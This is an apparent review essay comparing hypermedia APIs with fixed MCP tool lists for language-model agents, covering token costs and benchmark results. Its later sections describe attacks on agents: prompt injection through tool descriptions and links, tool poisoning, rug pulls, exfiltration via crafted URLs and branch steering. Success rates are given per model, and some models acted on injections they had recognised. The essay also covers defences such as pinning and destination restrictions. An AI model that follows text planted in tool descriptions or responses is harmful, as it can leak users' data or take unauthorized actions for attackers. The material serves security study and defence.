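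The purchases here most resemble a hypermedia API, because a checkout is a series of forms, each dependent on the one before. The HTML agent completed about 10 of the 15 purchases and the other agents about 14, a difference Steiner and colleagues attribute to trouble with navigation and forms. But this trouble depended on the model. In a December 2025 presentation that covered two more models, they reported that GPT-4.1 got a perfect score on the purchases through HTML, measured by the overlap between its products and the correct ones. A model can evidently complete a checkout form by form, although GPT-5 often failed to.

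Averaged over both models, the HTML agent used about 235,000 tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) and took six minutes per task, while the MCP agent used 112,000 tokens and took a minute and a half. Some of this difference comes from menus and other text that web pages include for human visitors and that a Siren response would leave out. But the HTML agent also needed an average of 23 steps per task, and a hypermedia API would still require a call to the model for each link the agent follows.

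The study doesn't show whether hypermedia or a fixed tool list works better, because none of the four agents had a hypermedia API's combination of compact data and step-by-step controls. HTML provides step-by-step controls but in bulky pages, while MCP provides compact data but with tools that the agent knows from the start. The shops' tools also covered only searching and buying, so the MCP agent had no large interface to find its way around.

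### The WebArena comparison

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper, favored APIs much more strongly. It tested agents on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of sites such as GitLab and Reddit. The browsing agent completed 14.8% of the tasks, an agent that called APIs completed 29.2%, and one that could do both completed 38.9%. In one task, the browsing agent used up 15 steps looking for a user's contributions to a project, while the API agent counted them with three lines of code.

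The API agent did not discover anything through links. The researchers collected the documentation for it, had a model write documentation where none existed, and created extra API functions for the Reddit copy. The low browsing score is also out of date. By October 2026, Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, listed a score of 71.6% for OpAgent, a system that combines Gemini 3 Pro with a separately trained vision model. People score 78%, according to Steel.dev's *WebArena* page, which also warns that results vary with the harness and the number of steps and retries it allows. Some of the old failures were scoring errors. *WebArena Verified*, an audit of all the tasks, reduced the number of successes wrongly marked as failures by about 11% for the agent it tested. The 2024 gap is therefore a poor guide to how much worse current agents do by browsing than by using an API.

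### Two company measurements

In a more recent comparison, the company nekuda ran its own benchmark in August on 49 tasks across eight websites (*WindTunnel benchmark run*, 2026). Some agents used WebMCP, in which the page gives the agent tools, and others worked from screenshots, the page's structure or both. The WebMCP agents succeeded in 97% of attempts, compared with 84–94% for the other methods, and were 3 to 11 times cheaper.

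WebMCP's lead in reliability came mostly from simple questions. On the 21 tasks that took one or two steps, WebMCP solved all 105 combinations of task and method, and the other interfaces solved 92. On the four longest tasks, which were bookings and purchases, WebMCP solved 15 of 20 combinations and the others solved 16. WebMCP's cost advantage was largest on these long tasks, because an agent that reads pages has to process a new page at every step.

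One of the four tasks was to buy a T-shirt as a guest. The WebMCP agents failed all 21 attempts, which made up most of their 25 failures in the run, while the others succeeded in 14 of 27. nekuda gives no reason, but the failing agents used several different models, so the most likely explanation is that the shop's tools lacked something the purchase required. A shop would quickly notice a broken checkout page but might miss a gap in a separate interface for agents. A hypermedia API could have the same kind of gap if its developers forgot a link.

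The benchmark provides little other evidence about hypermedia, because nekuda did not test whether tools that change with the state work better than fixed ones.

ora's *What agents actually reach* (2026), from a company that scans websites for their readiness for agents, reports how often agents used various resources on sites that had them. They used documentation pages in 88% of cases, llms.txt in 46% and an OpenAPI file in 17%. They typically opened the homepage on the first turn and got to the machine-readable files around the third or later.

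ora argues that agents neglect these files because nothing links to them. On the one site that had every type of file and linked to them properly, agents used the OpenAPI file 72% of the time. That is a single site, apparently ora's own, and the example ora shows from it is a developer's request for setup instructions, for which an OpenAPI file is an obvious place to look. ora also describes the 17% as a rate among sites where the file was present in one chart and among cases where agents reached it in another, and it names neither the models nor the number of runs. It is plausible that links help agents find such files, but these figures don't establish how much.

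Agents do not rely on links alone. They tried the address `/api` in about 11% of runs, though it existed in only about 2%. One agent tried the standard address for an API catalog on a site that had none. Most visits to homepages and documentation began with an address that the agent already knew. An agent with a general request tool will probably do the same in a hypermedia API.

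## Is it better to reveal actions step by step or describe them all in advance?

An agent that receives its available actions with each response has less to read and fewer irrelevant options at each turn, but it makes more requests, takes longer, and has less information about later steps. Step-by-step disclosure usually saves tokens once a service has more than a handful of actions, but its effect on success is less certain. Advocates of HATEOAS have mostly promised that clients will keep working when an interface changes, and there is almost no evidence on whether this holds for language models.

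In the coffee shop example, an agent that discovers actions step by step can learn about a problem too late. Suppose the user has a train at 10:30. With links, the model finds out about pickup times only after it has placed an order and tried to pay, and by then the earliest slot is 10:40. It can still cancel, but only because this shop accepts cancellations before payment. A model with the full list would see a `choose_pickup` tool at the start, which is at least a hint to check the wait before ordering. However, the same list might also include tools the model doesn't need to order one latte, such as those for refunds, gift cards and catering.

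### Counting the tokens

A model retains nothing between requests, so the harness resends the whole conversation and every tool schema at each turn. Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Tool Attention Is All You Need*, counted the tokens this takes for 120 simulated tools on six MCP servers. The schemas averaged 394 tokens each and took up 47,312 tokens per turn. In their alternative, the model always sees a short summary of each tool, and at each turn the harness adds full schemas only for the tools whose summaries best match the user's message, up to a maximum of ten. This reduced the count by 95%, to 2,368 tokens.

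That count seems to omit the summaries, which take about 4,800 tokens according to the same paper. Including them brings the total to roughly 7,200 tokens, still 85% less than the full list. Sadani and Kumar also give success rates of about 72% for the full list and 94% for the alternative, but no model carried out the tasks. They estimated the rates from their token counts and published data on how models get worse as their context fills up. The paper is therefore evidence that schemas can take up a lot of room, but not that agents do better without them.

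Describing every tool in advance also takes up context. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose MCP schemas used 40% of its context budget before the user had typed anything. Loading them on demand reduced this to under 5%. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that several now use tool search to load schemas on demand. One of them, Hermes, does so only when the schemas would otherwise fill more than 10% of the context.

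Links have a cost as well, because each response adds controls to the conversation. The following calculation is an illustration with invented task lengths. Suppose a task takes five turns with a fixed list and eight with links, since the agent needs three more requests to find its way. The list has N schemas of 394 tokens each, and the model reads all of them at every turn:

$$5 \times 394N = 1{,}970N$$

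Suppose also that each hypermedia response adds 360 tokens of controls, say four controls of 90 tokens each. The old responses stay in the context, so the model reads 360 tokens of controls at the first turn, 720 at the second, and so on:

$$360 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 8) = 12{,}960$$

Links use fewer tokens than the fixed list when there are seven or more tools (the break-even point is N ≈ 6.6). With 120 tools, the fixed list uses 236,400 tokens, about 18 times as many as the links.

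This leaves out everything else in the context, such as the harness's instructions. If these take F tokens, the model reads them three more times with links, and the break-even point becomes:

$$N = \frac{12{,}960 + 3F}{1{,}970}$$

With instructions of 10,000 tokens, links use fewer tokens than the list only if there are at least 22 tools. The list also has an advantage in long tasks, because the total number of tokens processed for accumulated controls grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. A harness could avoid this growth by deleting the previous controls whenever a new response arrives. The links in the example would then use only 2,880 tokens, and a "cancel" action that the shop has withdrawn would no longer be in the model's context.

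Prompt caching makes rereading cheaper. The model's provider stores its processing of the beginning of a prompt and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. Nakasuji (2026), in *Skill Blocks*, counts such tokens at 10% of their normal cost. With that discount, the eight batches of controls cost the full 2,880 tokens when they first appear, and the other 10,080 tokens count as 1,008. In full-price tokens, the example becomes:

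| | No caching | Caching within the task | Schemas cached before the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, five turns | 1,970N | 552N | 197N |
| Links, eight turns | 12,960 | 3,888 | 3,888 |
| Links are cheaper from | 7 tools | 8 tools | 20 tools |

Caching within the task hardly changes the break-even point, but it makes the choice less important. With 120 tools, it cuts the saving from links from about 223,000 tokens to the equivalent of 62,000. The last column applies when another conversation has recently used the same schemas. That could be common for a popular agent, since a fixed list can be the same for every user, while the controls for order 58 concern only one customer.

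Nakasuji also measured these costs for skills, the instruction files described earlier. In one design, the model starts with a core section and loads other sections through a tool. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments, each task needed only one of 16 procedures, and this design reduced input by 62.5% after the cache discount. But on SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark with a much shorter skill, it increased input by 48.4%, partly because the prompt pushed the model to load sections before answering. Giving the model short summaries, so that it rarely had to load anything, reduced input by 27.4% on the same questions. The saving depends on how much of the text the agent doesn't need and how often it loads more. Nakasuji detected no difference in success in the main comparisons, though the tests can't rule one out.

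The harness can matter more than how actions are revealed. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had agents do one software task on GitHub using either an MCP server with 44 tools or the command line. In 13 paired comparisons, the MCP version cost between 0.43 and 29 times as much as the command-line version. Even when all seven harnesses used only the command line, five of them cost 5 to 28 times as much as the other two, which were minimal and had no MCP support. The command line isn't hypermedia, since the model mostly knows the commands from training, but the result is a reason not to compare interfaces across different harnesses.

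The median failed run also used more input tokens than the median completed one (181,806 against 81,510). An interface that uses fewer tokens per turn could easily use more overall if it made the agent fail more often.

### Choosing from fewer options

A complete list of actions is only useful for planning if the model can find the right ones in it. In *Benchmarking LLM Accuracy in Real-World API Orchestration*, Pitt gave two models a task written as an email from a boss, along with OpenAPI documents for a growing number of endpoints (combinations of a method and an address). A good plan had to use five particular endpoints in the right order and convert between different kinds of identifiers. As the number of endpoints rose from 60 to 300, Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 51% to 30% and ChatGPT 5.1's from 63% to 49%. At 600 endpoints, the scores were about the same as at 300.

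Pitt did not test agents that discover endpoints through links. They might plan even worse, because they would have to start without seeing most of the five. Language models did the scoring, including GPT-5.1, which was also one of the two models tested, and Pitt's company, Orbital, builds an alternative to OpenAPI. Orbital's more compact format described the same APIs in 12,542 tokens instead of 62,337, which suggests a compromise. A short description of everything would let the model plan ahead with far fewer tokens.

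Adding even one tool can make a model less accurate. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on 300 conversations in which the model originally had only one tool. Adding a second tool with an overlapping description lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 71.0%. A hypermedia server would leave out the second tool only if it didn't apply in the current state. If both tools applied, the server would offer both, and the model could still confuse them.

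Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills*, compared the two approaches directly at Workday, a business software company. They put a random code in the text of each skill and asked the agent for the code from the skill that fitted a given request. The agent either saw the full text of every skill at once or saw only names and descriptions and then loaded one skill. Two of the three models they tested returned the right code this often:

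| Number of skills | Qwen3-8B, all at once | Qwen3-8B, on demand | Qwen3-14B, all at once | Qwen3-14B, on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 68% | 38% | 42% | 96% |
| 50 | 29% | 64% | 13% | 72% |
| 100 | 0% | 79% | 0% | 100% |

With 100 skills, the full text exceeded the study's 32,000-token context limit, so every run failed. Loading skills on demand used up to 82% fewer tokens but took an extra step. For Qwen3-8B with 50 skills, the extra step increased the average time from 1.75 to 2.01 seconds.

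The exact percentages are not very reliable. The tasks involved only five relevant skills, and Qwen3-14B oddly did better with 100 skills than with 50. The models are also small, and a larger one would probably handle a long prompt better. But the overall pattern supports showing less at once when the collection is large.

More levels of disclosure are not necessarily better. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) compared ways of giving agents access to whole books. With a single book, a strong agent searched the text, and step-by-step disclosure added nothing. With larger collections, one level of disclosure helped a lot, but adding a second level never helped as much and sometimes reduced accuracy. If this carries over from documents to actions, a hypermedia service should put common actions close to the entry point instead of behind a chain of menus.

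A capable agent may also ignore the route its designer intended. In *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases*, Cochran (2026) planned to measure how much an agent saves by reading a compact catalog instead of the large index of a 709-page wiki. In a pilot, the agent never opened the large index. It inferred the right page's location from the question and went straight there, so there was no such saving to measure.

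Guessing works less well when the agent doesn't know the interface. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office tasks in simulated services, agents without instructions for the command-line tools made over a thousand errors by inventing commands. An agent therefore needs a description of the interface, but finding the right one can also be difficult. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) tested 12 models on 95 everyday tasks with a large collection of MCP tools and found that retrieving the right tool was the main bottleneck. With hypermedia, the server helps by sending the relevant controls, but the agent still has to reach the page that has them.

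The form of a description matters less than one might hope. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) reports a pilot in which an agent diagnosed software faults under a limit of 3 to 12 steps. The agent got the same information about its tools in prose, as schemas, or as schemas with detailed error messages. The average run had 5.39 invalid calls with prose and 3.72 with schemas, and the detailed error messages made no further difference. But valid calls that did nothing useful for the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03. The total number of bad calls, including those that failed for other reasons, was almost the same.

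The agent completed no task under any condition, so the pilot doesn't show whether schemas help agents succeed. It had only eight tasks and used a very small model (half a billion parameters). Still, the result fits the Wikipedia puzzles, where nearly all calls were well formed but agents often went to the wrong pages.

### Responses that suggest the next step

Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, tested something closer to hypermedia. They built an interface for a work-order system used by companies with many stores. A search for overdue maintenance tickets might return a response like this, in shortened form:

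```
{
  "answer": "3 open tickets, 2 of them overdue",
  "confidence": 0.92,
  "evidence": [ { "type": "count", "detail": { "overdue": 2 } } ],
  "result_refs": [
    { "type": "ticket", "id": "T-38", "title": "Air conditioning",
      "actions": ["ticket.update", "ticket.close"] }
  ],
  "next_actions": [
    { "action": "ticket.escalate",
      "label": "Send overdue tickets to the manager",
      "ref_count": 2 }
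  ]
}
```

Each record comes with the actions that apply to it, and "next_actions" lists suggested actions for the result as a whole. The "ref_count" field is the number of records the suggested action would affect. As with Lane's "next" list, the suggestions name tools the agent can already find elsewhere. Lane's entries also include complete arguments, but here the agent has to fill them in.

The confidence score is meant to help the agent decide whether to continue or ask for confirmation. In Pan and Hou's calibrated version, 70% of the score comes from the tool's success rate over its last 100 calls and 30% from a value the tool's developer chose. That score mostly reflects how well the tool has worked lately and is much less informative about whether a particular result is right.

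The interface has other features that ordinary APIs lack. An agent can write "downtown branch" instead of the store's long identifier, and the server finds the store or returns several candidates. Riskier tools let the agent preview a change before making it and verify the result afterward. After an error, the server can return the cause and a suggested correction. It also checks permissions separately from the suggestions.

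Pan and Hou gave the model MiniMax-M2.7 the same 50 tasks with the new interface and with a conventional API. For the conventional API, the model also got extensive documentation and examples of how to look up identifiers and retry after errors. It had at most ten turns per task, and two people judged the results:

| | Conventional API | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 32 of 50 (64%) | 44 of 50 (88%) |
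| Errors from invented identifiers | 14 | 2 |
| Successful recoveries from errors | 2 of 16 | 8 of 11 |
| Tasks that needed human help | 11 | 3 |
| Calls per task | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Time per task | 3.1 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| Tokens per task | 1,840 | 2,520 |

The improvement is probably too large to be luck, but the experiment doesn't show which change caused it, because Pan and Hou changed the input, the steps, the responses and the error messages at once. The model completed 12 more tasks, and errors from invented identifiers also fell by 12. Much of the gain could therefore come from letting the model describe a store in words. A third run with every change except "next_actions" would have shown how much the suggestions contributed.

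Links could prevent some of the same errors because their addresses already include the identifier. But the agent would first need to find the right store by following links or using a search form.

The paper gives contradictory figures for tokens and time. In the main results, the new interface uses 680 more tokens and takes 1.5 seconds longer per task, but a later table lists savings of 680 tokens and 1.3 seconds per task. The increase in tokens is more plausible. At an average of 320 tokens each, the 3.2 new responses per task take 1,024 tokens, while the 4.8 conventional responses, at 80 tokens each, take 384, a difference of 640. The 1.3-second saving appears to be the 2.8 seconds that a failed call wastes minus the 1.5 seconds of overhead, which is not an average over the 50 tasks.

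Pan and Hou argue that the extra tokens are justified because the agent needs human help less often. That seems reasonable for this system, where an employee's time costs far more than 680 tokens. But they designed the interface themselves and tested it with one model on one system. A stronger model might handle the conventional API well enough to make the gap much smaller.

### Can an agent survive a change to the interface?

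The traditional case for HATEOAS is less about token use than about coping with API changes. Verborgh and colleagues wrote that when a server changes its interface, nobody has to reprogram the clients, because they receive different links. Vachtsevanou and colleagues likewise describe hypermedia clients as more resilient to API changes than clients built for one API. Beaumont and Collier designed their tic-tac-toe agents with a changing API in mind. But none of them reports changing an API and measuring whether the agents still succeeded.

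No published experiment appears to have given language model agents the same tasks through links and through a fixed interface, both before and after a change to the service. Such an experiment would settle the question for these models. Existing studies cover only parts of the question.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that renaming and reordering parameters in tool schemas lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by only 0.7 points, and that adding outdated examples or marketing language to descriptions lowered it by 1.3. The model saw the changed schema each time, so it could use the new parameter names. An agent can therefore also handle some changes to an interface described in advance, provided it has the current version.

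Renaming caused far more errors in the tests by Qi and colleagues, described earlier. They renamed the tools themselves and let the model choose among as many as ten, whereas here the model had only one tool, which kept its familiar name. A hypermedia agent would face the same difficulty if a service replaced a common link relation such as "pay" with an unusual one.

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) comes closest to testing agents that follow links. It uses an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions based on web design from different eras. The content and the 231 goals stayed the same, but the layout, the code and some of the steps changed. The model Qwen-3 VL 8B had a success rate between 20% and 28% on every version when it read the pages' HTML. When it worked from screenshots with labelled elements, its success rate varied from 3% to 21%. Reading the page's structure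 seems to make an agent less sensitive to redesigns, which is encouraging for hypermedia.

Training on a single version had the opposite effect. After training on the oldest version, the smaller Qwen-3 4B completed 23% of the tasks on that version but only 10% on the fifth, a modern design on which it had completed 19% without this training. After training on five versions, it completed about 30% on each of them and on the sixth, which it had not seen. A model that has learned one interface too well can evidently do worse when the interface changes, a little like a program with hard-coded addresses.

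These were small open models that failed most tasks even on the version where they did best, so stronger agents may behave differently. Ishmam and Marino also tested no agents with a fixed list of tools, so the study can't show whether links are more resilient than such a list.

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova et al., 2026) isolates changes more precisely. Most of its 87 modified tasks differ from the original in exactly one control, such as a date field that replaces a popup calendar, while the request and the test for success stay the same. This would be a good way to measure how an agent reacts to a changed form, but the published scores combine the original and modified tasks, so the effect of the changes is unknown.

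In the absence of direct results, it helps to separate several kinds of change. The table gives expectations for the coffee shop, not measurements. A saved list is one that a developer has copied into the agent's code, and a current list is one that the harness fetches again before each task:

| Change | Saved list | Current list | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| The address for orders moves | Fails | Works | Works |
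| "Pay" becomes "settle" | Fails | Probably works | Probably works |
| Customers must now choose a pickup time | Fails at payment | The tool is there, but the model must work out when to use it | The action appears when the customer needs it |
| "Order" now charges the card immediately | Charges the card unexpectedly | Depends on the description | Depends on the description |

Links clearly work better than a saved list for the first three changes. Compared with a current list, they help mainly with the new step and with changes made during a task. Much of the promised resilience may therefore come from having an up-to-date description, which MCP's `tools/list` can also provide.

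The last row shows the most dangerous case, because nothing fails. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. Some were silent, meaning every call still succeeded but the result was different. For example, one default setting in Node.js grew eightfold, which changed how a program split its uploads.

The researchers then checked repairs to programs that these changes had affected. Tests with typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, based on the release note for the change, reduced this to 6.5%. The study tested code repairs rather than agents choosing links, but a release note is the kind of out-of-band knowledge that hypermedia is supposed to make unnecessary. If the coffee shop starts charging customers as soon as they order, the "order" control can keep the same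 name, method, address and fields. Unless the shop adds the new effect to its response, the agent will order as before and find out about the charge afterwards.

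## What can go wrong when a service describes its own actions?

The coffee shop that began charging customers as soon as they ordered may have forgotten to update its label. A dishonest shop could leave the old label in place on purpose, and the agent would receive the same response. With hypermedia, the agent's only description of what each action does comes from the other party to the transaction.

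The layout of a web page helps shoppers tell the shop's buttons from a customer's review, but a language model gets the whole response as one stream of text. The response for order 58 could contain the shop's controls, a note from the barista and reviews by other customers, and the model may act on any of it. Willison wrote in 2025 that language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens". Security researchers call it prompt injection when a model follows text in the data it reads as if that text were an instruction from its user.

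The timing makes this worse because the service's text arrives in the middle of a task, when the harness already holds the user's login, an order is open, and the user has probably stopped watching.

### Six kinds of false or hostile description

The simplest failure is a label that misstates what a request does. Suppose the shop offers an action called "check pickup times" that also places an order. In HTTP, a GET request isn't supposed to change anything, and MCP lets a server mark a tool as read-only, but neither protocol enforces this. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can mark a tool as read-only and still use it to delete the user's files.

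Wrong labels are common even without an attacker. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers with the tools' code. About 10% of the tools didn't match their descriptions, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. According to its description, one tool for a trading exchange asked for the user's approval before submitting an order, but its code submitted the order directly. Another was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Many mismatches had ordinary causes such as outdated documentation. The researchers could find them only because they had the code, which a coffee shop's customer doesn't have.

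A description can also contain an instruction unrelated to its action. The text for "choose-pickup" might contain directions for entering a time, followed by an instruction to add a muffin to every order. The model reads the full text, but the user sees at most the action's name.

Some descriptions are accurate when the user approves them but change later, which security researchers call a rug pull. The user might approve an action that orders one coffee, and a month later the same action starts a daily subscription. According to *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for authenticating tool definitions, MCP clients typically don't check the full definition again after the user approves a tool. The MCP registry, a public directory of servers, keeps no versions of tool definitions (*Same Name, Different Server*, 2026), so a change in what a tool does leaves no trace there.

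Customers can create links too. If the shop displays reviews, one could contain a link labelled "confirm your order", and a model that reads it next to the shop's controls could mistake it for one of them. The reviewer needs no access to the shop's server. In an experiment in *Mind the Web* (2025), a planted notice falsely described a page as outdated and linked to an "updated" version. The agent followed the link to a news site unrelated to its task. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (2025) describes attackers using posts on trusted platforms such as Reddit to lead agents to malicious sites.

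A link in the shop's own response can also lead somewhere unexpected. A link to a courier's tracking page is useful, but the same field could contain the address of a stranger's website, or of a printer that the shop can't reach but the harness can, because it runs on the same office network. Opening an address can also give away information. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can try to make a model request an address with private data added to it, and then read the data in the receiving server's logs. Tool schemas can contain addresses too, and the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that looks after MCP, advises against fetching them automatically.

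A service's description of its actions can steer an agent even if it contains no false claims or instructions. If two shops sell the same latte and one describes its order action as the dependable choice for busy people, the agent may pick that shop more often. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), some edits to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use the tool up to ten times as often. Filters against prompt injection may not catch this, because they mostly look for suspicious instructions, as *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) notes.

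### Attacks through tool descriptions

No published benchmark seems to cover attacks through the links and forms of a hypermedia API. The closest evidence comes from MCP, where the server also supplies descriptions that the model reads. The security company Invariant Labs introduced the term "tool poisoning" in *MCP Security Notification* (2025), warning that malicious tool descriptions could lead to data theft and unauthorized actions.

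Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often poisoned tool descriptions mislead a model in *MCPTox*. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools in total and added one poisoned tool at a time to a server's list. The model then received an ordinary user request. An attack succeeded if the poisoned description led the model to misuse one of the server's legitimate tools, for example to read a private file, so the poisoned tool never had to run.

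Across 1,348 test cases and 20 model configurations, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, at 72.8%, and every model explicitly refused in fewer than 3% of cases. The most effective attacks, which succeeded 46.7% of the time, changed an argument in a call the model was going to make anyway, such as the recipient of an email. In the coffee shop, that could mean a delivery to the wrong address. More capable models were often more vulnerable, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models being better at following instructions. Attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 14% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 42% with it on.

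Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested newer models in July 2026. MCPTox had looked only at the calls that models wrote, but in this study the tools actually ran. Each agent had access to an honest server, with tools for handling files and sending web requests, and to a malicious one. A file in its workspace contained a planted secret. The researchers combined 45 attacks with 18 models and 12 harness setups, and 22.9% of the attacks succeeded. The models differed enormously:

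| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Most of these successes were calls aimed at the attacker's address or at a tool the attacker controlled. The researchers' own receiving server got a request in 8% of all scored runs and the secret itself in just under 3%. These figures are lower partly because of the experiment's design, in which many calls went to tools on the malicious server that only simulated sending data.

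A low rate in the table doesn't always mean that a model resists attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well the agents did their tasks without an attack, so a model that rarely used tools would look safe. In MCPTox, 71% of the attacks worked on DeepSeek-R1, compared with under 4% in this study, which is a good reason not to compare percentages between the two. Shaikh and Montaruli also based their attacks on published techniques, which newer models may have been trained on.

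Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have recognized many of the attacks, since it mentioned the poisoned description in 223 of its refusals. But recognizing an attack doesn't always stop a model from acting on it. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those cases it made the harmful call even after identifying the text as a prompt injection.

The choice of harness mattered much less. Nine of the 12 setups had success rates between 23% and 26%, and none of the 12 inspected the descriptions. The Pydantic AI framework had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it rejects tools with duplicate names, which some of the attacks relied on. The researchers sent five reports to four organizations, which rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library is expected to pass on descriptions exactly as it receives them. Microsoft replied that its documentation treats MCP servers as trusted.

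### How far do these results carry over to links?

There are reasons to expect attacks to succeed either more or less often with a hypermedia API. Wang and colleagues also took attack texts that other researchers had written for tool results and put them into tool descriptions, where they almost never worked. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning, the success rate was 0.1%. They argue that a tool result has more influence because it is the newest text in the context, whereas a description is one of many that the model has had since the start. The attack texts also didn't specify when the model should act.

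A hypermedia control arrives in the newest response and describes an action the model is about to consider. If the explanation is right, a poisoned control could work better than a poisoned tool description, but nobody has tested this.

However, the attacks in these studies relied on powerful legitimate tools, such as one that reads private files. An attacker can do much less through an agent that can only send requests to one coffee shop. This protection disappears if the agent's `http_request` tool accepts any address.

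In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to hypermedia, in which agents used the buttons and forms on web pages. In branch steering, an attacker uses false information on the page to lead the agent to choose a harmful option that its plan allows, or to enter a wrong value in a legitimate form. The attacker doesn't need to give the agent any instructions. An earlier paper, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), identified the problem and gave fake buttons as one example.

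Of 74 such attacks, 67 (90.5%) succeeded against an ordinary agent. The agent used a small, seven-billion-parameter model, and the researchers had designed the tasks around this weakness, so a leading model might do much better. Still, a hypermedia agent seems particularly exposed to such attacks because it has to choose every step from the contents of the latest response.

### Is a fixed list of tools safer?

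All the MCP attacks above used lists of tools described in advance, so a fixed list offers no protection by itself. Its advantage is that somebody can review it before the agent uses it. The table assumes that a developer has read and tested every tool once, and that the harness rejects any description that has changed since. Its entries are expectations and have not been measured.

| Problem | Fixed list, reviewed once | Links in each response |
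|---|---|---|
| False label | Testing may reveal it | The agent may find out only by acting |
| Hidden instruction | The reviewer can remove it | The model reads it before any person does |
| Description changed after approval | The harness can detect it | Hard to tell from a normal change |
| Link planted by a customer | It can't add a tool, but its text can still mislead the model | The model may follow it |
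| Link to another site or an internal address | The harness's code usually sets the address | Possible unless the harness restricts addresses |
| Persuasive wording | The reviewer can rewrite it | It can influence every choice |

The review becomes less useful over time. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites an 89-day study of 19,099 servers in which only 8.6% had their registry descriptions rewritten. The developers of the other servers may have had nothing to change, or they may have changed their code without updating the descriptions, as many developers in Shi and colleagues' sample evidently did.

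An approved description also doesn't stop the server from behaving differently. When an honest shop changes what an action does, the agent can learn of it sooner through hypermedia, because the new label arrives with the next response. Links may therefore work better than a fixed list for an honest service that changes often, although the fixed list works better against a dishonest one.

### Checking the description

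A harness can scan descriptions for suspicious text. Shaikh and Montaruli tried a simple scanner that looks for commands, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that recommended another tool on the same server. The scanner would probably raise more false alarms on hypermedia responses, because they routinely refer to other actions. For example, the busy coffee shop asked the customer to choose a pickup time and then pay.

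Pinning is more reliable against later changes. When the user approves a description, the harness stores a hash (a short fingerprint of the text) and asks for new approval if the hash changes. Zingrillo and colleagues tried five attacks that altered an approved description. Four succeeded without this check, and none succeeded with it. Whoever writes a description can also sign it cryptographically, which shows who wrote it and that nobody has altered it since. Both methods take very little computing, but neither shows that the description is true.

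*ProbeID* (2026) checks behavior as well. It records a tool's responses to test requests and compares later responses with them. In a test with tools that changed after approval, this reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. But it caught only three of seven changes on the registry's side, mostly because it had recorded too few test requests for the others. The method is also hard to apply to actions with consequences, since a harness would have to buy coffee each time it checked whether "order" still works.

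Pinning doesn't fit hypermedia well, because the responses are supposed to change. A harness could pin the definition of each kind of action, including its label, method, fields and stated effect, while the server would control when to offer it. "Cancel" could then appear and disappear, but an action the shop had just added would need approval first. The user would lose some of the benefit of discovering actions at runtime.

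### Restricting destinations

A list of permitted sites blocks links that lead elsewhere, but not links that misuse the site the agent is already on. Zingrillo and colleagues showed this with 19 attacks from WASP, a benchmark for web agents. A list of sites stopped the five attacks that led to another site, but the other 14 succeeded. In one of the 14, the user wanted to comment on a software project, and the attack was meant to add an access key to a different project on the same site. When the harness also had a list of approved operations for the site, it blocked all 19 attacks, and the legitimate tasks still worked.

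OpenAI points out that a permitted site may also redirect the agent to another one. In ChatGPT, the agent therefore opens an address automatically only if an independent web crawler has already found it on the public web, because such an address is unlikely to contain the user's private data. Otherwise the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning. OpenAI doesn't claim that this check makes the page's content trustworthy.

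This rule would be impractical for the coffee shop. No crawler has seen `/orders/58/payment`, so nearly every step would trigger a warning. A hypermedia harness would have to permit the shop's own site, check every redirect, and refuse addresses on the internal network.

### Keeping controls apart from other people's text

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes software that hides any content the site's owner can't vouch for, such as reviews, comments and advertisements, and puts placeholders in its place before the agent sees the page. If the agent needs information from the hidden text, it queries a second model. That model can return only a number, a date, yes or no, or a choice from a given list, so its answer can't pass an injected instruction to the agent.

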